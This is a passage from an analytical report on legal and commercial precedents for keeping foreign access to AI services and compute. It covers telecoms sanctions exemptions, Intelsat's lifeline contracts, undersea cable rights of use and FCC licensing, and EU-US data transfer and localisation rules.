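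The exemptions for Iran have grown to include some cloud services. In February 2014 the Treasury's General License D-1 let American companies provide services and software for personal communication over the internet, such as email, chat and social networking. General License D-2 replaced it in September 2022, while Iran was restricting internet access during mass protests. The new licence covered video conferencing, online maps, automated translation and the cloud services that support such tools. It also dropped the condition that communication be "personal", which had forced suppliers to find out what their Iranian users were doing.

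A hosted translation model would fit D-2 fairly easily. A company in Tehran that wanted to rent chips to train its own model probably would not qualify. The 1977 act's protection for informational materials excludes material that export law controls on national security grounds, so an exemption from sanctions might not help a foreign user of an export-controlled model.

### Telephone calls between the United States and Cuba

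The United States has embargoed trade with Cuba since 1962, but telephone service continued. When someone makes an international call, the caller's company normally collects the charge and pays a share to the company that completes the call. For decades the US government made AT&T keep Cuba's share in a blocked account. Cuba could not collect the money, so it had little reason to add lines, and most attempts to call the island failed.

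In the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, Congress stated that telecoms services between the United States and Cuba "shall be permitted". The US government then allowed payments to Cuba, and several American carriers opened better direct service in late 1994.

The payments soon became a target. In February 1996, Cuban fighter aircraft shot down two small planes belonging to a Miami exile group, killing four people. Relatives of three of the victims won about $187 million from Cuba in an American court, and tried to collect it from money that American carriers owed the Cuban telephone company. Some carriers withheld payments while the courts considered the claim, and in February 1999 Cuba cut those carriers' direct lines. That August, an appeal court ruled that the relatives could not take the telephone company's money to pay the Cuban state's debt.

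In 2000 Congress let the families collect from frozen Cuban funds. Cuba responded by imposing a 10% tax on calls from the United States. American carriers did not pay it, and in December Cuba cut direct service again. Callers could still reach Cuba through third countries, at higher prices. An American carrier restored a direct connection in 2015.

American law permitted the calls throughout these disputes, but Cuba cut the lines. An exemption for AI services would need to protect payments as well as the service, because a supplier that could not collect its fees might stop providing it.

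### Cogent and Lumen in Russia

An exemption also does not oblige a company to keep providing service. On March 4, 2022, eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American company Cogent began disconnecting its Russian customers, including the state-controlled carrier Rostelecom. Cogent, which carries internet traffic between other companies' networks, gave them almost no notice, though some got a few extra days. Lumen, another American carrier and one of the largest serving Russia, announced its withdrawal a few days later.

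US law did not require Cogent or Lumen to leave Russia. Cogent told customers that sanctions and the uncertain security situation made service impossible. Its chief executive also said the company did not want to give the Russian government another tool for its war. Lumen cited a greater security risk inside Russia.

On April 7 the Treasury issued General License 25, which authorised telecoms involving Russia and the services, software and equipment needed for internet communication, including email and web hosting. If the licence had been issued sooner, it might have resolved Cogent's concern about sanctions, but not Lumen's concern about security. The Bank Melli case had already suggested that telecoms companies can be as cautious about sanctions as cloud suppliers.

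Russia stayed online because other foreign carriers kept their connections and took over much of the traffic. They could do so quickly because all internet carriers use the same technical standards, whereas hosted AI models are not interchangeable in that way.

### Intelsat's lifeline contracts

Intelsat began in 1971 as a treaty organisation of 85 countries that operated a global satellite system. It charged every country the same price for the same type of service and could ask members for more money if its revenue fell short. Members gave it immunity from legal process in their courts. By the 1990s, private satellites and undersea cables were competing with it. On July 18, 2001, it transferred its satellites to a private company, also called Intelsat, which was subject to American law.

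Many poorer countries depended on these satellites for international calls. They worried that the new company would raise prices, or that the US government would use it to cut off countries it disliked. The members therefore kept a small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise the company. In a Public Services Agreement with ITSO, Intelsat promised to maintain global coverage, give every country fair access and serve "lifeline" customers.

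Katkin describes who qualified for a lifeline contract:

- 69 countries with an income below $755 a person or fewer than three telephone lines per 100 people
- 27 countries or territories without an affordable alternative for any of their international traffic, and 14 more that lacked one for particular links
- countries at the other end of a lifeline customer's existing links, for those links only
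- any country that had lost every other connection in an emergency, normally for up to six months
- new countries that were poor enough or had few enough telephone lines

Until 2013, Intelsat could not charge lifeline customers more than it had before privatisation, and those customers had to commit to only a year at a time. These terms were generous, but the price ceiling protected customers less each year because satellite prices were falling. ITSO therefore spent months negotiating a price index with Intelsat so that customers with little bargaining power could pay market prices.

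The lifeline promise probably cost Intelsat little. In 1997–98, routes that no other carrier served brought in only $19 million of the $263 million earned from Intelsat service on US international routes. Once a satellite was in orbit, using it to serve another remote country cost almost nothing.

If Intelsat broke the Public Services Agreement, ITSO could take it to arbitration, for which it had a fund of $500,000. A lifeline customer could also sue under its own contract. In 2006 ITSO asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, for stronger protection, including a requirement that Intelsat put up security over some of its satellites, such as a lien or a letter of credit. According to Intelsat's *Request for Commission Action to Update the ITSO Conditions* (2020), the FCC adopted two conditions in 2008: Intelsat had to remain a party to the agreement,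 and any successor had to take on the same duties. The FCC did not intend these conditions to enforce the agreement.

ITSO could not make the US government approve new satellites. In 2001 Intelsat planned to launch a satellite on a Chinese rocket to serve China, Russia, India and the Middle East. The State Department refused an export licence for technology the launch needed, and Intelsat cancelled the satellite, but its existing service continued. American chip controls have also mostly limited expansion while letting existing service continue. Katkin thought the president lacked the power to order Intelsat to stop serving a country, but that Congress could do so by passing a law that overrode the treaty.

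Katkin predicted that the lifeline contracts would survive if Intelsat went bankrupt. This was never tested, because the last contracts expired in 2019, before Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020.

The Public Services Agreement survived Intelsat's bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company reject some contracts, but Intelsat kept this one. The FCC's *Intelsat S.A., as debtor-in-possession, (Transferor) and New TopCo S.A. (Transferee)* (2022) kept the two licence conditions in place when the company emerged from bankruptcy. They continued to apply under the FCC's *Applications of SES S.A. and Intelsat S.A* (2025) after the Luxembourg satellite company SES bought Intelsat. The 2008 condition on successors therefore worked, though ITSO still seems uneasy about another bankruptcy. Its *Tentative Agenda* (2025) for the next assembly includes a legal opinion on why US bankruptcy law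 cannot void the agreement.

Until 2013, ITSO ran on money set aside at privatisation. Since then it has depended on payments from Intelsat, the company it supervises. Two three-year funding deals worked well. ITSO began arbitration against Intelsat in late 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy prevented a final decision, according to ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025). Some member states paid to keep ITSO running, and it still owed them the money in 2025. That July, Intelsat began paying ITSO in monthly instalments, according to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025).

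Intelsat argued that the agreement left the amount of funding to negotiation. It also told the FCC that it had never failed to provide the coverage and access it had promised. The FCC declined to intervene in what it considered a contract dispute.

The member governments had one stronger way to put pressure on Intelsat. A treaty amendment that took effect in 2017 protects their claim to the original orbital positions and frequencies if Intelsat gives them up, misuses them or declares bankruptcy, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). Governments could then reassign the positions and frequencies to another company that accepted the public service duties. But Intelsat kept its licences when it went bankrupt. Taking them away could have interrupted the service that the amendment was meant to protect.

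By the time the lifeline contracts ended, many of these countries had other connections. Intelsat noted in 2020 that more than half the world's population was online, up from about 8% in 2001. ITSO (2026) still lists lifeline service among SES's duties, but ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) calls for new measures to secure it because the contracts have ended. A country that still depends on satellites has a general promise of fair access but no guaranteed price.

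### The revocation of China Telecom's authority

A government can also cut off customers in its own country by expelling a foreign supplier. China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, provided telecoms services in the United States under authorisations it applied for in 2001 and 2002. In 2007 it gave the US government written assurances about security, and the FCC made compliance with them a condition of the company's authorisations.

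In April 2020 the FCC ordered the company to explain why it should keep its authorisations. About 18 months later the FCC revoked them and gave the company 60 days to stop the services they covered (FCC, 2021). It found that the Chinese government could exploit or control the company, and that the company had broken its assurances. The FCC also had classified evidence, but said it did not need this to justify the decision.

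China Telecom asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn the revocation, and lost in December 2022. The court noted in the public version of its opinion that the FCC had held two rounds of written submissions and one of public comments (D.C. Circuit, 2023). It ruled that the company had no right to more than this written hearing, according to Justia's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. FCC* (2023).

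Other Chinese carriers met the same objection. China Mobile applied for an authorisation in 2011, and the FCC refused it in 2019 because of the company's ownership, as the D.C. Circuit (2023) recounted in a later case. The FCC also revoked China Unicom's authorisations, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one judge dissenting. The FCC also licenses undersea cables that land in the United States, so it can raise similar ownership concerns about them.

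China Telecom had held its authorisations for nearly 20 years, but that did not protect them once the US government's view of China changed. The company did at least get reasons, time to respond and review by a court. A foreign data centre operator that depends on a BIS export licence has less protection, because Congress has exempted BIS's export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. The operator could still argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers.

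### What carries over to compute

Blocking telephone calls harms people in both countries. If the United States blocked calls to Cuba, people in Miami would be unable to reach their relatives and could vote against the politicians responsible. Carriers in both countries would lose revenue. When an American cloud company cuts off a hospital in Nairobi, it loses a customer, but few Americans notice. The prospect of losses on both sides therefore protects access to compute much less than it protects telephone calls. Even calls are not always protected, since Cuba has at times chosen to cut its lines.

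Some compute customers have people both in the United States and abroad, as Legion LegalTech did with its Canadian developers. These companies have more reason than others to lobby in Washington for continued foreign access.

Governments also have more reason to fear what foreigners might do with AI than with telephone service. An ordinary phone call rarely adds much to another country's military strength, whereas fear of cyberattacks led to the Fable 5 order. A blanket exemption like those for telecoms is therefore unlikely for the most capable models. An exemption for particular uses, such as running hospitals or translating public information, would be easier to defend. Governments would need to write it before a crisis and include payments, software updates and replacement parts as well as the service.

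A lifeline promise would cost an AI supplier more than it cost Intelsat. Suppose a cloud company with 100,000 chips reserves 7% of them for lifeline customers, roughly the share of revenue that Intelsat's least competitive US routes brought in. If other customers would pay $3 an hour per chip, the reservation costs about $184 million a year (7,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3), minus whatever the lifeline customers pay. The company would have a strong reason to take the chips back during a shortage, when lifeline customers would find it hardest to get compute elsewhere.

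Intelsat's experience suggests several terms for a promise of access to computing power. The price should fall when market prices fall, and the promise should last until the customer has a real alternative, not end on a fixed date. The supplier's successors should have to take on the same duties. The supervising body should also have its own money, because ITSO had to negotiate its budget with the company it was supposed to supervise.

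## Precedents from undersea cables

Undersea cables carry almost all internet traffic between continents, and companies often buy capacity on them for decades at a time. They usually buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU), a right to a fixed share of a cable's capacity that the seller cannot revoke at will. An IRU can protect the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt, but it gives little protection against governments, which decide whether a cable may come ashore.

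### Owners, users and landing licences

Many cables belong to a consortium of telecoms companies. In December 1997, 14 companies including AT&T and China Telecom agreed to build a cable linking China and the United States, with landings in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Guam. The agreement for the China-US Cable Network (1997) gave each company a seat on the management committee, which could decide by majority vote but could not reduce any member's rights. Other cables have a private owner. Global Crossing, for example, built its own cables across the Atlantic and Pacific and sold capacity to other carriers.

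A company that owns no part of a cable can buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU) in it. Under the consortium agreement for APCN 2, an Asian cable, an IRU gives its holder no ownership and no vote on how the members run the cable.

A cable also needs permission from the countries where it lands, so a government at either end can stop it. Under the American law cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Meta, nobody may land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a licence, which in practice the FCC issues. The president may refuse a licence, or revoke one after notice and a hearing, to protect US security or American interests abroad.

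### The terms of a right of use

In August 1999 Exodus, an American company that ran data centres for websites, bought capacity from New York to London and Frankfurt. The main terms of Global Crossing and Exodus' *Capacity Purchase Agreement* (1999) were:

- The right lasted until each ocean cable had been in service for 25 years.
- Exodus paid a 10% deposit soon after signing and the rest when each circuit was ready. It could recover the deposit if a circuit was at least six months late, but its other payments were non-refundable.
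- Exodus also paid a fixed annual maintenance charge, in quarterly instalments.
- If Exodus broke the contract, Global Crossing had to send a warning and wait 15 days before suspending service.
- Global Crossing could retire a cable early only if its maintenance company and the holders of at least 85% of the capacity agreed.
- While Exodus kept to the contract, Global Crossing's lenders could not interfere with its use of the capacity.

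These terms protected Exodus well against Global Crossing and its lenders, but not against governments. Each side's duties depended on getting and keeping the government licences it needed, and the contract defined force majeure to include any government action or failure to act. Neither company could claim lost revenue from the other, however long an interruption lasted. If a government had closed the cable in its fifth year, Exodus would have had little chance of recovering what it had paid for the remaining twenty years.

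### Two tests in bankruptcy

In the late 1990s, companies laid far more cable than their customers needed, and the price of capacity collapsed. Exodus filed for bankruptcy in September 2001, Global Crossing in January 2002 and the American carrier WorldCom that July.

WorldCom agreed to buy a 20-year right to use six optical fibres around Baltimore from a smaller company, Cambrian. It paid $575,000 for the right and $216,000 for maintenance. Cambrian filed for bankruptcy the next day.

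Cambrian then sold nearly all its assets to PPL Prism. The two agreed that Cambrian would try either to get out of its contract with WorldCom or to make WorldCom pay more to keep it, and that they would split any extra money. This was a case of hold-up, since WorldCom had already paid in full. WorldCom refused and sued PPL Prism.

In May 2006, Judge Gonzalez ruled for WorldCom in *In re WorldCom, Inc*, holding that its right to use the fibres was a form of property, closest to a sale for a term of years. The contract identified the exact fibres and gave WorldCom exclusive use of them for a fixed period, paid for in advance. WorldCom supplied its own equipment to send signals and could buy full title at the end for $10. PPL Prism knew about the right when it bought the network, so it had to respect it and let WorldCom reach the fibres.

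WorldCom did not get the maintenance it had paid for. Cambrian dropped the maintenance contract and PPL Prism had never taken it on, so WorldCom had to look after the fibres itself. Its only recourse for the $216,000 was an unsecured claim against a bankrupt company.

The ruling is a narrow precedent. Gonzalez declined to rule on the legal nature of IRUs in general, and the court that approved Cambrian's sale had expressly preserved WorldCom's rights. A lawyer in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Magic Words to Preserve an Interest in an IRU?* (2014) knew of no other case in which a judge had treated an IRU as ownership.

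The case also concerned fibres on land, to which the buyer attached its own equipment. Exodus, by contrast, had bought an amount of undersea capacity, and Global Crossing ran the equipment and controlled the routing, so a court would find it harder to identify a particular thing that belonged to Exodus.

The buyer's position is weaker still if it has paid for capacity but not yet chosen it. In March 2001 the carrier 360networks prepaid $100 million for capacity on Global Crossing's cables in Asia and across the Pacific, and had two years to choose the routes. Global Crossing's subsidiary Asia Global Crossing guaranteed the deal. 360networks spent no cash, because Global Crossing companies bought a larger amount of North American capacity from the 360networks group at the same time.

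By October 2002 Asia Global was willing to buy back the $100 million credit for $12 million, roughly what 360networks expected to recover if Asia Global went bankrupt. That deal fell through, and Asia Global filed for bankruptcy in November. It sold its network to a company that did not take on the guarantee.

In 2005 Judge Bernstein held in *In re Asia Global Crossing, Ltd* that Asia Global had repudiated the guarantee by selling the network. But two years later he rejected 360networks' whole $100 million claim, because the company had ordered nothing in 22 months and could not prove that it would have ordered anything before the deadline.

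A cloud customer that prepays for credits is in a similar position to 360networks. Some contracts also make customers pay for capacity they never choose. Global Crossing and Qwest's *Indefeasible Right of Use Agreement* (1999) required Qwest to spend $140 million on capacity within two years or pay the difference, which it could then use as credit for two more years.

### The Pacific Light Cable Network

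In 2017, subsidiaries of Google and Facebook (now Meta) and a Hong Kong company, Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC), applied to land a cable in the United States. The Pacific Light Cable Network would connect Los Angeles with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. The FCC gave the companies temporary permission to build and test the American end while it considered the application. They had laid most of the 12,800-kilometre cable by June 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics' *White House's Team Telecom recommends FCC block US-Hong Kong cable*.

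On June 17, 2020, a group of US security agencies known as Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection. NTIA's *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant* (2020) also opposed PLDC's participation because PLDC's ultimate parent was a Chinese company, Dr. Peng. In August the applicants withdrew their application, and the Google and Facebook subsidiaries applied again without PLDC or the Hong Kong connection.

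The FCC (2022) granted that licence on January 26, 2022, allowing the companies to use two of the main cable's six fibre pairs, one for Google's traffic to Taiwan and one for Meta's to the Philippines. The section leading to Hong Kong is disconnected. PLDC still owned the other four pairs when the FCC granted the licence, but nobody may use them to connect the United States to Hong Kong. Each working pair can carry at least 24 terabits per second. If the idle pairs are similar, about 96 of the cable's 144 terabits per second are unused.

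Google and Meta also had to sign security agreements with the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's agreement with Meta, the company's subsidiary must:

- be able to cut traffic between the United States and the Philippines within 24 hours of notice
- keep PLDC away from the equipment and operation of the Philippine route
- not recreate the Hong Kong link by joining its route directly to a cable between the Philippines and Hong Kong
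- employ a security officer who is a US citizen and whom the agencies have approved
- let the agencies vet anyone who will have unescorted access to the American equipment

Both companies must also assess risks to sensitive data every year and seek connection points in more Asian countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*. The department justified the agreements by citing the Chinese government's efforts to obtain Americans' personal data and its access to data through Chinese companies. If Google or Meta breaks its agreement, the FCC can declare its licence terminated without further steps.

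The US government had never granted a full licence for the Hong Kong route, so it did not break a promise to PLDC. The companies had built the cable on temporary permission, at their own risk. But the conditions also affect customers who had nothing to do with Hong Kong. A business in Manila that relies on this cable depends on an American company that must be able to disconnect it within a day.

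### Pressure on SeaMeWe-6

The US government can also influence cables that do not land in the United States. The consortium behind SeaMeWe-6, a 19,200-kilometre cable from Singapore to France, had to choose between a Chinese builder, HMN Tech, and an American one, SubCom. In February 2021, HMN Tech offered to build it for $475 million and SubCom for about $600 million, according to Asia Times.

American officials lobbied for SubCom through their embassies. A State Department official told Reuters that HMN Tech might put surveillance equipment inside the cable, but gave no evidence. The US government also gave $3.8 million in training grants to five telecoms companies along the route. It warned that it would bar American companies from buying capacity on the cable if HMN Tech won, according to Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project*.

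SubCom (2022) announced in February 2022 that it had the contract. China Telecom and China Mobile, which together were due to own 20% of the cable, left the consortium, but China Unicom stayed. Reuters' sources said the two companies withdrew because the Chinese government would not approve their involvement if SubCom built the cable. The consortium therefore lost two investors and gave up the lower price by choosing SubCom.

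The threat to bar American customers would have mattered because a consortium needs to sell its capacity. The same pressure could work on a data centre abroad that hopes to rent computing power to American companies. The US government also intervened in projects other than SeaMeWe-6. Reuters counted at least six private cable deals in the Asia-Pacific region over four years in which it kept HMN Tech from winning the work, or forced companies to reroute or abandon direct links between American and Chinese territory.

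### The American cable rules of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the FCC adopted its first comprehensive update of the cable rules in 25 years. SubTel Forum explains that the FCC will now presume it should refuse certain applications from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", a US legal category that includes China and Russia. The final text, published that October as the FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), also requires annual reports from existing licence holders that meet the foreign-adversary criteria or whose cable lands in such a country.

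Under the 2025 rules, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Locks Down Undersea Internet Cables Against Global Threats*, licence holders may not grant or extend an IRU or lease that would give a foreign-adversary company control of the terminal equipment. This equipment sends and receives the light signals at the shore end of a cable. A foreign-adversary company with ten years left on an existing right could apparently use those years but not add to them. Options to renew, which are common in these contracts, may therefore be worth less than buyers expected.

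On June 25, 2026, the FCC adopted rules requiring the companies that own or operate terminal equipment to hold licences too. The FCC (2026) called this equipment one of the most vulnerable parts of a cable network. Many companies can use a general "blanket" licence, but those under foreign-adversary control cannot.

The 2026 rules give existing owners some protection. Akin Gump's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* explains that the disqualifications apply only to "new" terminal equipment, meaning equipment that the company did not own or operate before the rules took effect. A Chinese carrier could therefore keep equipment it already had but might be unable to take over more. Companies may still have to file annual reports on existing equipment if, for example, they operate it from a foreign-adversary country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine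 Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*.

The FCC was gentler here than when it revoked China Telecom's authority, and its approach was closer to that of most American chip controls. But existing owners cannot assume this will last. In a 2025 draft, the FCC sought comments on requiring existing licence holders to remove equipment and services that it had listed as security risks.

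### Britain and the German cables in 1914

War removes even these protections. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut the German telegraph cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to rely on radio and on neutral countries' cables, which made its messages easier for Britain to intercept. After the war, the victors kept most of the German cables.

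Germany laid its own cables to the United States partly to avoid depending on British companies, which dominated the industry. But the cables ran through the Channel, where the British navy could easily reach them. In 1902 Britain completed a route around the world that came ashore only in British territory, so no other government could close a landing station. Few countries today could make their computing power as independent of other countries, because they would need their own chip factories as well as data centres.

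### Reserved cloud capacity

Customers who reserve cloud capacity usually get less protection than WorldCom had. The cloud company typically promises that a certain type of machine will be available for one to three years, or only gives a discount in return for a commitment to pay. It chooses the machines, controls the building and can move the customer's work. These arrangements lack most of the features that persuaded Gonzalez to treat WorldCom's right as property. If the cloud company went bankrupt, a court could let it drop the contract, and the customer would have to claim its money back alongside other creditors.

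The largest cloud companies are unlikely to go bankrupt soon, but some smaller AI cloud companies have borrowed heavily and pledged their chips as security. Their customers could ask for a term like the one that protected Exodus's capacity from Global Crossing's lenders. A customer could also get something closer to property if the contract identified particular servers, gave the customer exclusive use of them and let it arrange maintenance if the operator failed to.

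None of these terms would override an export control or make a government renew a licence. The customer could still lose updates and spare parts, much as WorldCom lost maintenance on fibres it kept.

### Alternative routes and substitute suppliers

A cable user can stay connected after a cut if other cables serve the same route. The FCC's licence for the Pacific Light cable mentions three other systems serving the route between the United States and Taiwan, and two serving the Philippines. Networks can redirect traffic automatically, and users rarely know which cable carries their data. If the remaining cables are crowded, the connection slows but may still be good enough for email and payments.

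Suppose a country has three cables, each out of service 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down at once 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of the time, or about an hour a year. In practice, failures can coincide. Reuters' *Inside the US push to steer Vietnam's subsea cable plans away* reports that all of Vietnam's main cables had faults between late 2022 and early 2023, sometimes at the same time.

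The calculation does not work for three American AI suppliers, because one US government order could stop them all. If the chance of such an order is 5% a year, adding another American supplier leaves it at 5%. A supplier under a different government would reduce the risk of losing all access at once, if it did not depend on the same American chips or cloud services.

Replacing an AI supplier is also slower than rerouting data, since the customer has to test the new model before relying on it. A customer that moves to another company's chips may first have to rewrite its software. Even then, suppliers may be unable to deliver enough chips, because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced ones.

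## Precedents from data transfer and data localisation laws

A customer's own government can stop a foreign supplier's service even when the supplier is willing and legally free to provide it, usually through laws on data. Data transfer laws let personal data leave the country only if the recipient will protect it, while data localisation laws require certain data to stay in the country. Either could stop a hospital from using an AI model that runs on servers abroad.

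On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. It also offered refunds to people who had bought a subscription that March, which is more than Anthropic announced when it suspended Fable 5.

### Transfers from the EU to the United States

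The easiest way to send personal data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that another country protects personal data well enough. For the United States, these decisions have covered only companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules. A European business can send data to those companies without examining American law.

The first of these arrangements, Safe Harbour, began in 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems challenged Facebook's transfers, and the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from July 2016 until July 2020, when the court struck it down too. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found both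 times that US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

The court gave companies no notice. In 2015 national regulators softened the ruling by delaying coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016. In 2020 companies had no transitional period, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) warned its clients, and the next arrangement came three years later.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020) ended Privacy Shield but upheld standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the European Commission and signed by the companies sending and receiving the data. Data kept crossing the Atlantic after the ruling, mostly under these clauses.

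The standard contractual clauses survived because they include no judgement on whether American law is adequate. An adequacy decision is a judgement about a whole country, so if it is wrong, the decision fails for every company at once. A contract cannot bind American intelligence agencies, but World Law Group's *The CJEU confirms the validity of the Standard Contractual Clauses* explains that this did not make the clauses invalid. According to Wahl (2020), in *EU-US Data Transfers*, the court upheld the clauses because they contain mechanisms for achieving the necessary protection.

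The main mechanism requires the sender and the recipient to check whether the recipient's country protects the data adequately. If it does not, the sender must suspend the transfer, or a regulator may prohibit it. The European Commission rewrote the standard contractual clauses in June 2021 in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914*, which remains in force. Law Insider's *Common use of Final Provisions Clause in Contracts* reproduces a term that lets the sender end the contract if the recipient does not restore compliance within a month of a suspension.

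Standard contractual clauses have lasted as a legal tool partly because regulators can stop individual transfers that rely on them. In May 2023 the Irish regulator decided that Meta's clauses did not adequately protect Facebook users' data. It fined the company €1.2 billion and gave it about five months to stop sending the data to the United States. The European Commission adopted its third adequacy decision for the United States in July, before the deadline, so Facebook never had to stop. A smaller company in Meta's position could not have counted on governments reaching a new agreement in time.

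### The 2023 framework

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, is still in force. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). To meet the court's earlier objections, the US government created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints about surveillance.

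Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, and lost on September 3, 2025. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers where the DPF stands post Latombe* (2025) explains that the court required protection substantially equivalent to the EU's, not identical. The court also accepted that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, as long as a court could review the collection afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

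On October 31, 2025, Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements. He asked the court to annul the framework itself or send the case back, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Microsoft has joined the case on the Commission's side. In *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows*, two of its executives, Palmer and Benn (2026), write that the result will decide whether the company and its business customers can keep using the framework. The court had not ruled by November 19, 2026.

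A US ruling has since added another threat to the framework, which relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to make companies keep their privacy promises. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court let the president dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that EU law requires an independent regulator and that the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The group added that the Data Protection Review Court exists only under an executive order, which a president can change at any time. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, had already called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

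In July 2026 the board of European data regulators asked the Commission to review the framework. Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for it, described an "ongoing assessment" but expected no consequences. She also said the ruling did not affect the EU's other transfer tools, such as the clauses.

Klingvall is right that the clauses do not depend on the FTC, and they are a good backup if a European court strikes down the framework on narrow grounds. They are a much poorer backup if American law changes, because the executive order's limits on surveillance also protect data sent under the clauses. If a president withdrew the order, companies using the clauses would have to reconsider whether American law still allowed them to continue.

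A European customer of an American AI company can reduce this risk by using a data centre in the EU, but cannot always remove it, because EU regulators also treat data as transferred when support staff in the United States can see it.

### Local storage in Russia and India

Russia's experience suggests that storing data at home does not alone give much protection from foreign decisions, though supporters of localisation often argue that it does. Who can run the service seems to matter more.

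Since September 2015, Russian law has required companies that collect Russians' personal data to keep it in databases in Russia. LinkedIn, the American professional network, did not comply, and a Moscow court ruled against it in August 2016. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had the site blocked that November, a week after LinkedIn lost its appeal. By then the company had known about the law for over two years, but its more than 6 million members in Russia had no warning except news of the court case.

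Some foreign companies complied with Russia's data localisation law, including PayPal, according to the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor. PayPal still suspended its services in Russia in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even if its Russian customers' records were stored in Russia, nobody there could run the service without the company.

Russian card payments held up much better. In 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of US sanctions. Russia responded by building a national system to process card payments inside the country, and required the two companies to use it from 2015. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, cards already issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops. The national system had the machines, software and legal authority to approve payments, as well as the data. The closest equivalent in AI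 would be an open-weight model that a local company already runs on chips in the country.

India's rule has not faced a similar test. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing all data about Indian payments only in India. It later explained that they could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy within a day. If a company processed payments abroad and then withdrew, the data stored in India would therefore not keep payments going.

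In 2021 the Reserve Bank barred three American card companies from taking new Indian customers because they had not complied:

- Diners Club, from May 1 until November 2021
- American Express, from May 1, 2021, until August 2022
- Mastercard, from July 22, 2021, until June 2022

Existing cards kept working, so the bans protected current customers much as a savings clause would. But they also affected Indian banks. RBL Bank had been issuing about 100,000 new credit cards a month, all on Mastercard's network. It signed a contract with Visa at once but expected to need eight to ten weeks to connect its systems, even though the change was orderly and the two companies provide similar services.

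### SWIFT's move to Switzerland

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that runs a messaging service for banks, moved its European data although no law required it to. It used to keep a copy of all its messages at a centre in the United States. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury demanded records from that centre to trace terrorists' money, and newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. SWIFT then built a centre in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it stopped copying messages between European banks to the United States.

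Washington now needed Europe's agreement to see those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first deal in February 2010 and approved a second in July, which required the EU's police agency, Europol, to check each American request. The move gave Europe some control over Washington's ability to monitor the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

Governments still used SWIFT as a chokepoint even though it had servers in Europe. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because EU law required it to. In November 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks after American pressure, although the EU opposed the American sanctions. Its European servers could have carried the messages, but SWIFT and its member banks had too much to lose in the United States.

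### Data embassies

A data embassy, which Euronews (2019) describes as a room full of servers abroad, protects a government's data from the country that hosts it. Estonia became interested in the idea after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, because an attack could destroy the servers that ran Estonian public services. It signed a data embassy agreement with Luxembourg on June 20, 2017. The servers in Betzdorf, Luxembourg, hold Estonia's land, population and business registers, among other records.

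The treaty text appears in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved it. The government's notes to the bill say that the site is not legally an embassy. The Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies, does not apply, so the two countries wrote out the protections they wanted:

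- No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- Nobody may search or seize the premises or the data.
- Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from "every form of legal process".
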